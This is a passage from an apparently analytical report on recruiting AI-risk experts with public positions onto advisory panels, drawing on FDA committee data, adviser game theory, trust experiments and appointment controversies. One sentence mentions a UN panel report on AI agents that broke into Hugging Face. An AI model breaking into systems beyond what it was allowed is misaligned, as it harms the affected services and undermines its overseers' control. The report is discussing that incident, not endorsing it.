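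Whoever writes the questions can also influence the decision. Suppose an agency will restrict an AI model only if the model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company's safeguards are too weak. Of 13 advisers, five believe both, four believe only that the model is capable enough, and four believe only that the safeguards are too weak. If the agency asks two separate questions, each gets a 9–4 majority, and the agency can say that its advisers support both grounds for a restriction. If it asks directly whether to restrict the model, the same advisers, voting sincerely and with the same beliefs, vote 8–5 against.

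AI bodies such as the UN's scientific panel write reports instead of voting on set questions. Their drafters have to decide how to describe disagreement, much as the FDA's chairs once decided how to count a conditional yes, and a report does not show how many members would have preferred different wording. Calculations based on vote counts apply poorly to these bodies, because one determined member may be able to hold up a text that needs general agreement.

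### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can strengthen a panel's lean as well as correct it. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups, and everyone gave their views anonymously before and after the discussion. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and views within each group became more similar.

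Psychologists offer two main explanations. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already support, and they like to be at least as committed as those around them. Professionals are affected too. Sunstein, Schkade and Lisa Ellman found in 2004 that US federal appeals judges, who sit in threes and are assigned to panels largely by chance, voted in a more partisan way when presidents of the same party had appointed all three. When a president of the other party had appointed one of the three, the other two voted more moderately.

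A panel is sometimes right to reach a more extreme view than any of its members held beforehand. Suppose three advisers each start at even odds that a model is dangerous, and each runs a separate test whose result is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Each should then put the odds of danger at 2 to 1, or 67%. If they share their results, they should multiply the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three have read the same test report, they should stay at 67%. People who signed the same letter on AI risk have often read the same few papers, as have people who dismiss the risk, so a panel drawn from only one of these groups is more likely than a mixed panel to count the same evidence twice.

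The Colorado experiment probably overstates the effect on a scientific panel, whose members see outside evidence and hear from staff and companies. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many discussions with balanced briefing papers, trained moderators and randomly chosen groups, and participants have not consistently moved to extremes. The risk is greatest for a panel made up entirely of signatories or entirely of sceptics, because its members already lean the same way and nobody presents the other side's arguments.

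### When a partisan adviser helps

Economists have studied the opposite possibility, that a biased adviser can be useful, in models of an official who depends on a better-informed adviser. In one simple example, the official decides how much testing a company must do before releasing an AI system, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount equals the system's danger on the same scale. The adviser knows the danger, but the official knows only that every level is equally likely.

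In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why such advice becomes vague when the two want different things. Suppose the adviser always wants 0.1 more testing than the official does, and both know it. If the official believed every report, an adviser who knew the danger was 0.4 would report 0.5. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add more to compensate, and exact figures would become useless. The official can still believe a rough message. In the most informative arrangement that both would stick to, the adviser says only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the official sets testing at the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those levels, so the adviser has no reason to lie whether the danger is above or below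 0.3.

The official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then about 0.18, compared with 0.29 without any advice. Letting the adviser decide would reduce it to 0.1, since the choice would always be 0.1 too high, but a public body usually cannot give away its legal duty. If the adviser wanted at least 0.25 more testing than the official, the official could learn nothing from the advice.

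Crawford and Sobel's result depends on an adviser who is willing to mislead and whose claims nobody can check. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that people in laboratory versions of the game told the truth more often than the theory predicts. The result also assumes that the official knows which way the adviser leans. A public statement on risk helps with that, because an agency can discount advice only for a lean it knows about, such as a tendency to worry.

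Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second adviser who also knows the danger and speaks after the first. If both want more testing than the official does, consulting the second never helps, because neither has any reason to correct the other's exaggeration. If one wants more testing and the other less, consulting both does help. If the worried adviser says the danger is 0.8 when it is really 0.5, the sceptic will object, so the official can put more trust in a claim the sceptic doesn't dispute. Letting the first adviser reply to the second can bring out the whole truth.

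This works only if both advisers know the facts and at least one of them has fairly moderate aims. Neither adviser knows how great the risk of an AI catastrophe is, so a sceptic's objection may show only that the sceptic disagrees. Krishna and Morgan's model fits narrower questions better, such as whether a company has described its safety tests accurately.

The first two models assume that someone already has the information. In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) asked who will look for it. Suppose nobody knows how dangerous an AI model is, and the official pays an investigator according to whether the findings change the decision. An investigator who changes the decision by finding evidence of danger will stop there, because evidence of safety could only cancel the first finding. If the official instead uses two advocates, one arguing for more testing and the other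 for less, both have a reason to keep searching, and the official hears both sides.

Advocates serve an official poorly when they can invent evidence or hide facts that hurt their case, or when one side has far more money or better access. Unequal access is a serious problem in AI because a company has inside knowledge of its own model, while an outside critic may get a few weeks of access or none.

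Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) comes closest to the subject of public statements. Its adviser has the same goals as the official but a different opinion about the facts. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is dangerous and the adviser thinks 50%. A test that takes effort to run gives a warning for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A warning would raise the official's estimate to 31%, and a clean result would lower it to 3%. The adviser expects a warning half the time, and so expects the official's estimate to average about 17% after the test. An adviser who shared the official's 10% estimate would expect the average to stay at 10%, and so would have less reason to run the test.

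In this model the person who disagrees works harder because they expect the evidence to prove them right. A financial interest does not have the same effect, because an adviser who owns stock in the company but agrees with the official expects the test to leave the official's estimate at 10% on average. Che and Kartik's argument is therefore a reason to treat advisers' opinions differently from their financial interests, and it applies to sceptics as much as to signatories.

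A drawback of disagreement is that the adviser may keep quiet about a clean result. An official who knows this will be suspicious when the adviser reports nothing, which gives the adviser another reason to run the test and show a warning if there is one. The benefit of disagreement disappears if there is no test to run, if the company refuses access, or if the adviser can fake the result. It also depends on the adviser gathering evidence, and members of FDA committees mostly judge evidence that the company and the agency bring them. Furberg, who had done his own analysis of Bextra, was an exception.

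All four models assume that advisers care about the decision. A member of a large panel knows that one vote seldom changes the result and may care more about a good personal record. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* analyses this motive, using FDA committees as its main example, and concludes that it can distort a large panel's advice. Someone who has signed a letter on AI risk has an extra reason to think about their record, since a reporter can compare the vote with the letter. A public sceptic has a similar reason, and neither adviser would be voting mainly to influence the agency.

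### How often the FDA follows its committees

A majority vote has an effect only if the agency acts on it. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. For 298 of them, they could compare a vote with what the agency did, and the two agreed in 262 (88%). The table gives the figures for new drugs.

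| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because eight drugs later went to a second vote, which replaced the first. Committees had first rejected six of these drugs and supported two. The FDA approved all eight.

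The FDA eventually approved almost all the drugs its committees voted for and a third of those they voted against. Many of the approvals after a no vote followed new evidence, so not all of them were rejections of the committee's advice. But the FDA rarely called the committee back to review that evidence. When the committee tied, the FDA approved the drug in four cases out of five.

Committees supported most drugs and the FDA approved most drugs, so some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. If the votes on new drugs had been unrelated to the decisions, the two would still have matched about 62% of the time. They actually matched 88% of the time, which is a strong connection but does not show that the votes caused the decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have persuaded the agency or predicted what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may have set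 up committees to favour the decision it wanted. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found this agreement to be the most consistent result in the field, but a consistent correlation is compatible with all three explanations.

Assuming that the votes caused the decisions gives an upper limit on the effect of appointments. Suppose an agency acts after 97% of yes votes and 33% of no votes, as the FDA eventually did with new drugs. On the 13-member panel with independent votes, three certain supporters raise the chance of a majority from 23% to 62%. The chance that the agency acts then rises from 48% to 72%. The chance of a majority therefore rises by 39 points, but the chance of action rises by only about 25, and by less if the agency was partly following its own judgment. No AI body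 has a record from which to calculate these rates.

### When the agency overrules its advisers

A negative vote that fails to stop an approval may still delay it. Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Weak evidence probably explains much of the difference, since it would both lead to a negative vote and slow the approval.

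Overruled advice also stays on the public record, where others can use it. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, after a negative committee vote and strong pressure from patients. The head of the drug centre, who had expressed concern that a rejection could endanger the manufacturer financially, overruled the agency's own scientific reviewers. In 2021 the agency approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after an almost unanimous vote against it. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of Daval's study, and a congressional inquiry found that the agency and the company had worked together inappropriately. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug two years later. Medicare reviewed the evidence itself, so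 the committee's vote was not the only reason for the limit, but the vote had made the weakness of that evidence public.

The FDA does not have to answer its advisers in detail. When it approves a drug after a negative vote, it usually does not explain why it disagrees, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. For aducanumab, the agency did publish a written rebuttal, which Daval and colleagues regard as a model for other cases. A rebuttal lets outsiders judge whether the agency found a flaw in the advice or simply preferred another answer.

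Sometimes the agency is stricter than its advisers. It asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra two months after a majority had voted to keep the drug on sale, and it asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab that a committee had voted to keep. So a panel that leans towards the industry does not guarantee the result the industry wants.

An agency can also avoid being publicly contradicted by its advisers by not consulting them. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said in September 2025 that it "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. The FDA held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's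 *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. It also went against its advisers in three of the seven cases counted by the investment bank Jefferies, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. If the FDA had still disagreed with its advisers at the long-run rate of 12%, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more disagreements in seven cases, so the agency had probably become less deferential.

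Meetings resumed on 30 April 2026 after a gap of nine months. That July, advisers voted to let specialist pharmacies make four substances that were popular with wellness influencers and that the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The votes were so close that appointing a few different advisers could have reversed them.

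## Public trust in advice from experts with known positions

An agency that accepts its advisers' recommendation still needs other people to trust the advice. Doctors choose what to prescribe, parents choose whether to vaccinate their children, and companies choose whether to comply or sue. If these people distrust an adviser because of a letter the adviser once signed, even sound advice may achieve little. This objection to appointing signatories applies whether or not signing has affected their judgment.

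### How much a known position should cost

Some distrust is reasonable. In the earlier example of a test that gives a warning for 80% of dangerous AI models and 20% of safe ones, a warning raised the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 31%. That assumes the listener trusts the adviser to report whatever the test shows. Now suppose the adviser has signed letters about AI risk, and the listener thinks there is a probability *h* that the adviser would announce a warning whatever the test showed. The announcement is then *B* times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, where

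*B* = (*h* + 0.8(1 − *h*)) / (*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*))

With *h* at 0, *B* is 4. With *h* at 0.5, *B* is only 1.5, and the listener's estimate should rise to just 14%.

The listener should discount only the message that people expect from the adviser. If an adviser expected to warn of danger reports that the test found nothing, the listener should give that report full weight, however large *h* is, because someone determined to warn would not have made it. A signatory who clears a model is therefore as believable as a neutral expert, and so is a well-known sceptic who calls a model dangerous.

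Real audiences may be harsher or more forgiving than this. Most experiments on the subject have used climate scientists.

### Scientists who recommend policies

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults the biography and one Facebook post of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson. The post came in six versions, from plain information to support for a specific policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, Wilson lost credibility only when he backed new nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. None of the versions changed people's trust in climate scientists generally.

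However, the experiment could easily have missed a small penalty. About 206 people read each version, so the difference between two versions had to reach about 0.19 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true penalty had been 0.15 standard deviations, the researchers would have detected it only about a third of the time.

Later work suggests a penalty of about that size. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans rated two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave talks and interviews. They rated the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but found both equally persuasive. In a second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking trains with one who only taught and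 did research. The arrested scientist again seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and people also trusted that scientist's field less.

These experiments probably overstate how much signing a letter reduces trust in an expert. Everyone rated both scientists in turn, which draws attention to the contrast. In the first experiment, the non-activist claimed to speak as "a neutral expert", while the activist denied any strong divide between research and activism. Someone who signs one letter about AI has rarely made such a sweeping claim.

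Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that 2,856 Americans who read about a protest against oil and gas drilling gave a scientist who joined it as much credibility as one who only endorsed it. The scientist's involvement also did not reduce trust in environmental scientists in general. But as Thürmer and colleagues point out, the comparison included no scientist who had stayed out of the matter. The result therefore shows that protesting does little further damage to the credibility of a scientist who has already taken a side, but not whether taking a side reduces credibility in the first place.

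Public trust also depends on what an expert recommends. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns, but not when the articles called for regulation. They also cite a survey in which 51% of Americans, including 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans, agreed that scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

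If people judge AI experts as they judge climate scientists, signing the one-sentence extinction statement should reduce public trust in an adviser very little, because the statement proposes no policy. Signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence might reduce trust somewhat more, as advocating nuclear power did for the fictional Wilson. Both estimates depend on that comparison, and people may react differently to experts in a field they have only recently heard of.

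### When the position is partisan

Endorsing a political candidate damages trust far more. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect on each candidate's supporters, in standard deviations.

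| Opinion | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The endorsement hurt *Nature*'s reputation for knowledge even more than its reputation for fairness, although it contained no scientific error that readers could have noticed. It also made Trump supporters less likely to request *Nature*'s article when Zhang offered them articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for it, compared with 37% in the comparison group. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

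In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone reacted two to three times as strongly to its endorsement as those who had been sure it would. If the same holds for advisers, appointing Bengio would tell people little they didn't already know, because his views are famous. A panel's reputation could suffer more if a reporter discovered after the first meeting that an obscure member had signed a statement on AI risk. However, Zhang measured trust minutes after people read about the endorsement, so some of the damage may have faded later.

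Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that between 2016 and 2022, 44% of 97,737 American academics on Twitter took a side on at least one of five contested topics, such as abortion or immigration. The figure for American users generally was 7%. They also asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political tweets, and repeated the experiment with 2,000 more people.

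| Academic's apparent politics | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral academic | Loss of willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The responses behind these averages differed by party. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and marked down Republican ones. Republican respondents generally preferred moderately Republican academics to neutral ones. The overall penalty for holding one side's views therefore depends heavily on the audience. In a further test with economists, sharing research on a politically charged subject lowered their credibility among people who disliked its implications, even without a sign of party loyalty. That is closer to an AI researcher's position, since a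 paper on catastrophic risk can put off a reader who has never heard of any letter.

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiments showed. Some experts may therefore keep quiet about AI because they overestimate the harm to their reputation, which would leave agencies with fewer candidates whose reasoning is on record.

So far, opinion on AI risk has not divided neatly by party. The early signers of the 2025 statement included both Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. While that lasts, the climate experiments are probably a better guide than Zhang's to how signatures affect trust. But Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, and his administration has fought publicly with Anthropic, whose leaders are among the best-known signatories. If people start to read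 a signature as a sign of party loyalty, the loss of trust from appointing signatories could grow from Thürmer's 0.15 towards Zhang's 0.85.

### Telling people about a conflict

The usual way to protect advisers' credibility is to publish their interests so the audience can allow for them. An adviser's public statement on risk already discloses their opinion in the same way. Experiments on financial conflicts of interest show two ways disclosure can fail.

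*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment with about 150 students. Some guessed the value of jars of coins from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jars closely and advised the guessers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was high. The table shows the average results, rounded to the nearest dollar.

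| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, kept secret | $20 | $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose incentive was disclosed raised their suggestions by a further $4. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little to cancel the exaggeration, so their estimates rose by about $1 even though they now had good reason to lower them.

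Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, the same problem that made exact reports useless in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel morally licensed to push their own interest because they have warned the listener.

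Later experiments differ on how often this happens. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure helps mainly in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect in another coin-jar experiment. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Government advisers do not compete for clients in that way, though their reputation among colleagues may have some of the same effect.

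Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study in which Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins after the state required companies to disclose payments. A similar federal law barely changed average payments. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), a *PLoS Medicine* editorial, reports that the share of members with drug company ties on the panel that revised American psychiatry's diagnostic manual rose from 57% to nearly 70% after the psychiatrists' association adopted a new conflict of interest policy.

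None of these experiments tested advisers who disclosed an opinion. An AI adviser who announces "I signed the pause letter" is not paid more for a high estimate, but might still exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because the announcement makes them feel free to argue like a campaigner. Researchers could test this by replacing the cash incentive in the coin-jar experiment with a sincere difference of opinion.

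Together, the two lines of research suggest that audiences may overreact to advisers' political positions and underreact to their financial interests. Trump supporters rated *Nature* as much less knowledgeable because of an endorsement unrelated to its vaccine articles, while guessers made too little allowance for their advisers' direct financial incentive to mislead them. An agency that chose advisers to please the public could therefore end up tolerating financial conflicts of interest, which are more dangerous than political positions.

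### Trust in vaccine advice since 2025

Kennedy's replacement of the US vaccine committee tested whether changing advisers can restore trust. He said in June 2025 that a "clean sweep" was necessary to re-establish public confidence in vaccine science. KFF, a health research organisation, has regularly asked Americans whether they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The share who trusted it a great deal or a fair amount was 63% in September 2023, 57% in July 2025, 50% in late September 2025 and 47% in January 2026.

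Trust fell six points in the 22 months before July 2025 and ten points in the six months after. The most recent drop, from 50% to 47%, is small enough to be chance, but the total fall since 2023 is not. Democrats accounted for most of the latest decline. If trust rose among people who had thought the old advisers too close to industry, it did not rise enough to offset the decline.

The polls cannot isolate the committee's effect on trust because they cover the CDC as a whole. The White House also fired the agency's director in August 2025, and the January poll followed the cut in the number of vaccines recommended for all children. People may have been reacting to Kennedy himself, regardless of who sat on the committee. Still, the results fit Zhang's experiment, in which a visible political choice reduced one group's trust in an institution and raised the other's very little.

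### Christiano and Burns

People chosen for AI posts have mostly drawn objections for reasons other than having signed a public statement on AI risk. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to its new AI Safety Institute. At least two anonymous sources told the site that staff feared his association with Effective Altruism and with longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One also complained that the hiring had been rushed.

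The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced Christiano's appointment the following month and praised the expertise of the institute's new leaders. He took the job, and no wave of resignations became public. His high estimates of the chance of an AI disaster were already well known, but the reported complaint was about the movement he was linked to. That kind of complaint is harder to answer, because an association shows only who else holds similar views, whereas an official can check an estimate against the reasons given for it.

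In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Accounts of what happened next differ. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

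Someone who has just left an AI company would ordinarily have a conflict of interest in testing its models. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and neither account mentions that as a problem. Anthropic was in an open dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Politics is therefore a more likely explanation than a general rule about former employees, although the department has not confirmed either.

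His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). That November, the Associated Press said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*). Choosing a director without ties to Anthropic had not settled doubts about the centre's independence.

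### The UN panel and its funders

Critics have objected to both the funding and the views of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund created with technology wealth. The panel did not publish the amounts, the conditions or its members' individual interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

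Ahmed (2026) went further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times on 25 September, alleging that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, which named OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That does not establish that a donor changed a finding. The dispute was about the donors' money, not about anyone signing a public statement.

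Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the UN checked panel candidates' declarations of interests for conflicts before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Outsiders cannot see the declarations, so they have to trust the UN's assessment. The checks therefore do not make the panel more credible to people who distrust the UN.

The July criticism also touched on panel members' views. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's report put catastrophic risk and the most advanced models ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems. They observed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question those members' integrity, but wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics.

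The panel's next publication, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, drew a sharper response. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel treated a company's carelessness as a technical fault in the model. The panel did not take a side on the probability of human extinction. It reported that some experts find extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The critics have a stronger case about the choice of subject, since a panel can report every opinion fairly and still reveal its leaning by what it studies first.

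The objection does not depend on whether Bengio or anyone else signed a letter. The UN's *Panel Members* describes the 40 members by region and professional background, which does not show how many signed one.

### Bengio's roles in Britain

In November 2026 Kahl, who writes the newsletter *Governing Silence*, questioned how several of Bengio's British roles fitted together. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with him as chair. The report needed researchers and writers who answered to Bengio, and Mila could employ them.

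That July the government named Bengio to the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a programme that funds research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the programme had £27 million and supported 60 projects, one of them led by Bengio at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, or about 2.6% of the fund.

According to Kahl's summary, a minister replied in the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants and that the LawZero money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. The minister did not answer when asked what interests board members had declared and who had stepped aside. The government confirmed that it had assessed conflicts of interest for the Mila contract but did not publish the assessment or a summary.

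Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The government had announced both the grant and Bengio's connection to LawZero. It remains unclear whether the board helped set the programme's priorities before the first call for proposals, which came out on the day the government announced the board. If it did, keeping its members away from individual grants would not fully separate them from the money. There had been no official finding when Kahl wrote.

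The objection concerns Bengio's overlapping roles and public money for organisations he founded, and does not depend on his statements about extinction. It would apply equally to a sceptic who advised a programme that funded the sceptic's own laboratory.

### Objections to industry ties and to sceptics

Critics of industry influence have objected to advisers regardless of their outlook. Axios reported that a UN agency was convening the AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, objected to the members' employers, calling the commission "full of Big Tech executives". The site reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, would chair the commission jointly with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the members. The commission went ahead, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening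 US-China divide* treats it as a sign that company leaders now have a permanent seat in AI diplomacy.

Republicans have raised a similar complaint about people who worry about AI. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows in the Biden administration might be serving their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, came from a Georgetown University centre that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already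 agree with them, which is the same selection effect.

The best-known objection to a sceptic of AI risk concerned David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he had kept hundreds of technology investments that his policies could help. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the government had granted him ethics waivers. He stayed influential, and Straight Arrow News still described him as an outside White House adviser in July 2026.

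The table sorts the seven cases by the grounds for objection that critics gave or that reporters attributed to them. "No" means only that the reported objection did not include that ground.

| Case | Public position on AI risk | Money | Employer or affiliation | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Only by association | No | Yes, a movement | No |
| Burns | No | No | Yes, Anthropic | Probably |
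| UN panel | Yes, in its choice of topics | Yes, donors | No | Partly, over influence from governments |
| Bengio in Britain | No | Yes, a contract and a grant | Yes, organisations he founded | No |
| AI for Good Commission | No | Indirectly | Yes, technology companies | No |
| Buchanan | No | Yes, a donor's investment | Yes, a university centre | Yes |
| Sacks | No | Yes, his own investments | No | Yes |

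A ban on signatories would have kept Bengio off the UN panel and the British board, but for a reason his critics did not give. It would not have changed the donors' influence, the unpublished declarations or the executives' seats. A ban on outspoken sceptics would likewise not have addressed the complaint about Sacks, which was about what he owned.

Nobody appears to have polled the public about any of these bodies before and after the dispute. Most people have probably never heard of them. The bodies first need the trust of ministers, company lawyers, and the scientists they hope to recruit.

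## Rules for recruiting experts who have taken positions

Most disputes over AI advisers concerned money and overlapping jobs. The rules of AI advisory bodies also deal mainly with these issues and barely cover advisers' public statements. Older scientific bodies have worked with outspoken experts for much longer, and some treat an opinion quite differently from a shareholding.

### What AI bodies ask of their members

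The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets brief rules for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it covered potential and perceived conflicts as well as actual ones. The final text has no recusal rule and does not mention public statements. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*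 that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution.

According to the UN's FAQ, more than 2,600 people applied, or about 65 for each seat. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine's representative alleged that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone, and it abstained. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Tucker and colleagues could not find such a procedure in the panel's first report, published five months later.

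The European Union's panel helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act, and its rules are much more detailed. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses up to 60 experts through an open call and publishes their declarations of interests. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The application form mentions public statements, but the regulation's articles on independence do not.

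That form is part of the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Candidates list jobs, advisory posts and research support from the past five years, and any current holding above €10,000 in a company in the field. Under the heading "Public statements and positions", they must declare any expert opinion or testimony they gave for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and any post in which they defended an opinion on the panel's subject. The policy director of a campaign group would therefore have to declare that post, but a professor who signed the pause letter in a personal capacity would not have to declare the signature, though they could mention it under a final catch-all question.

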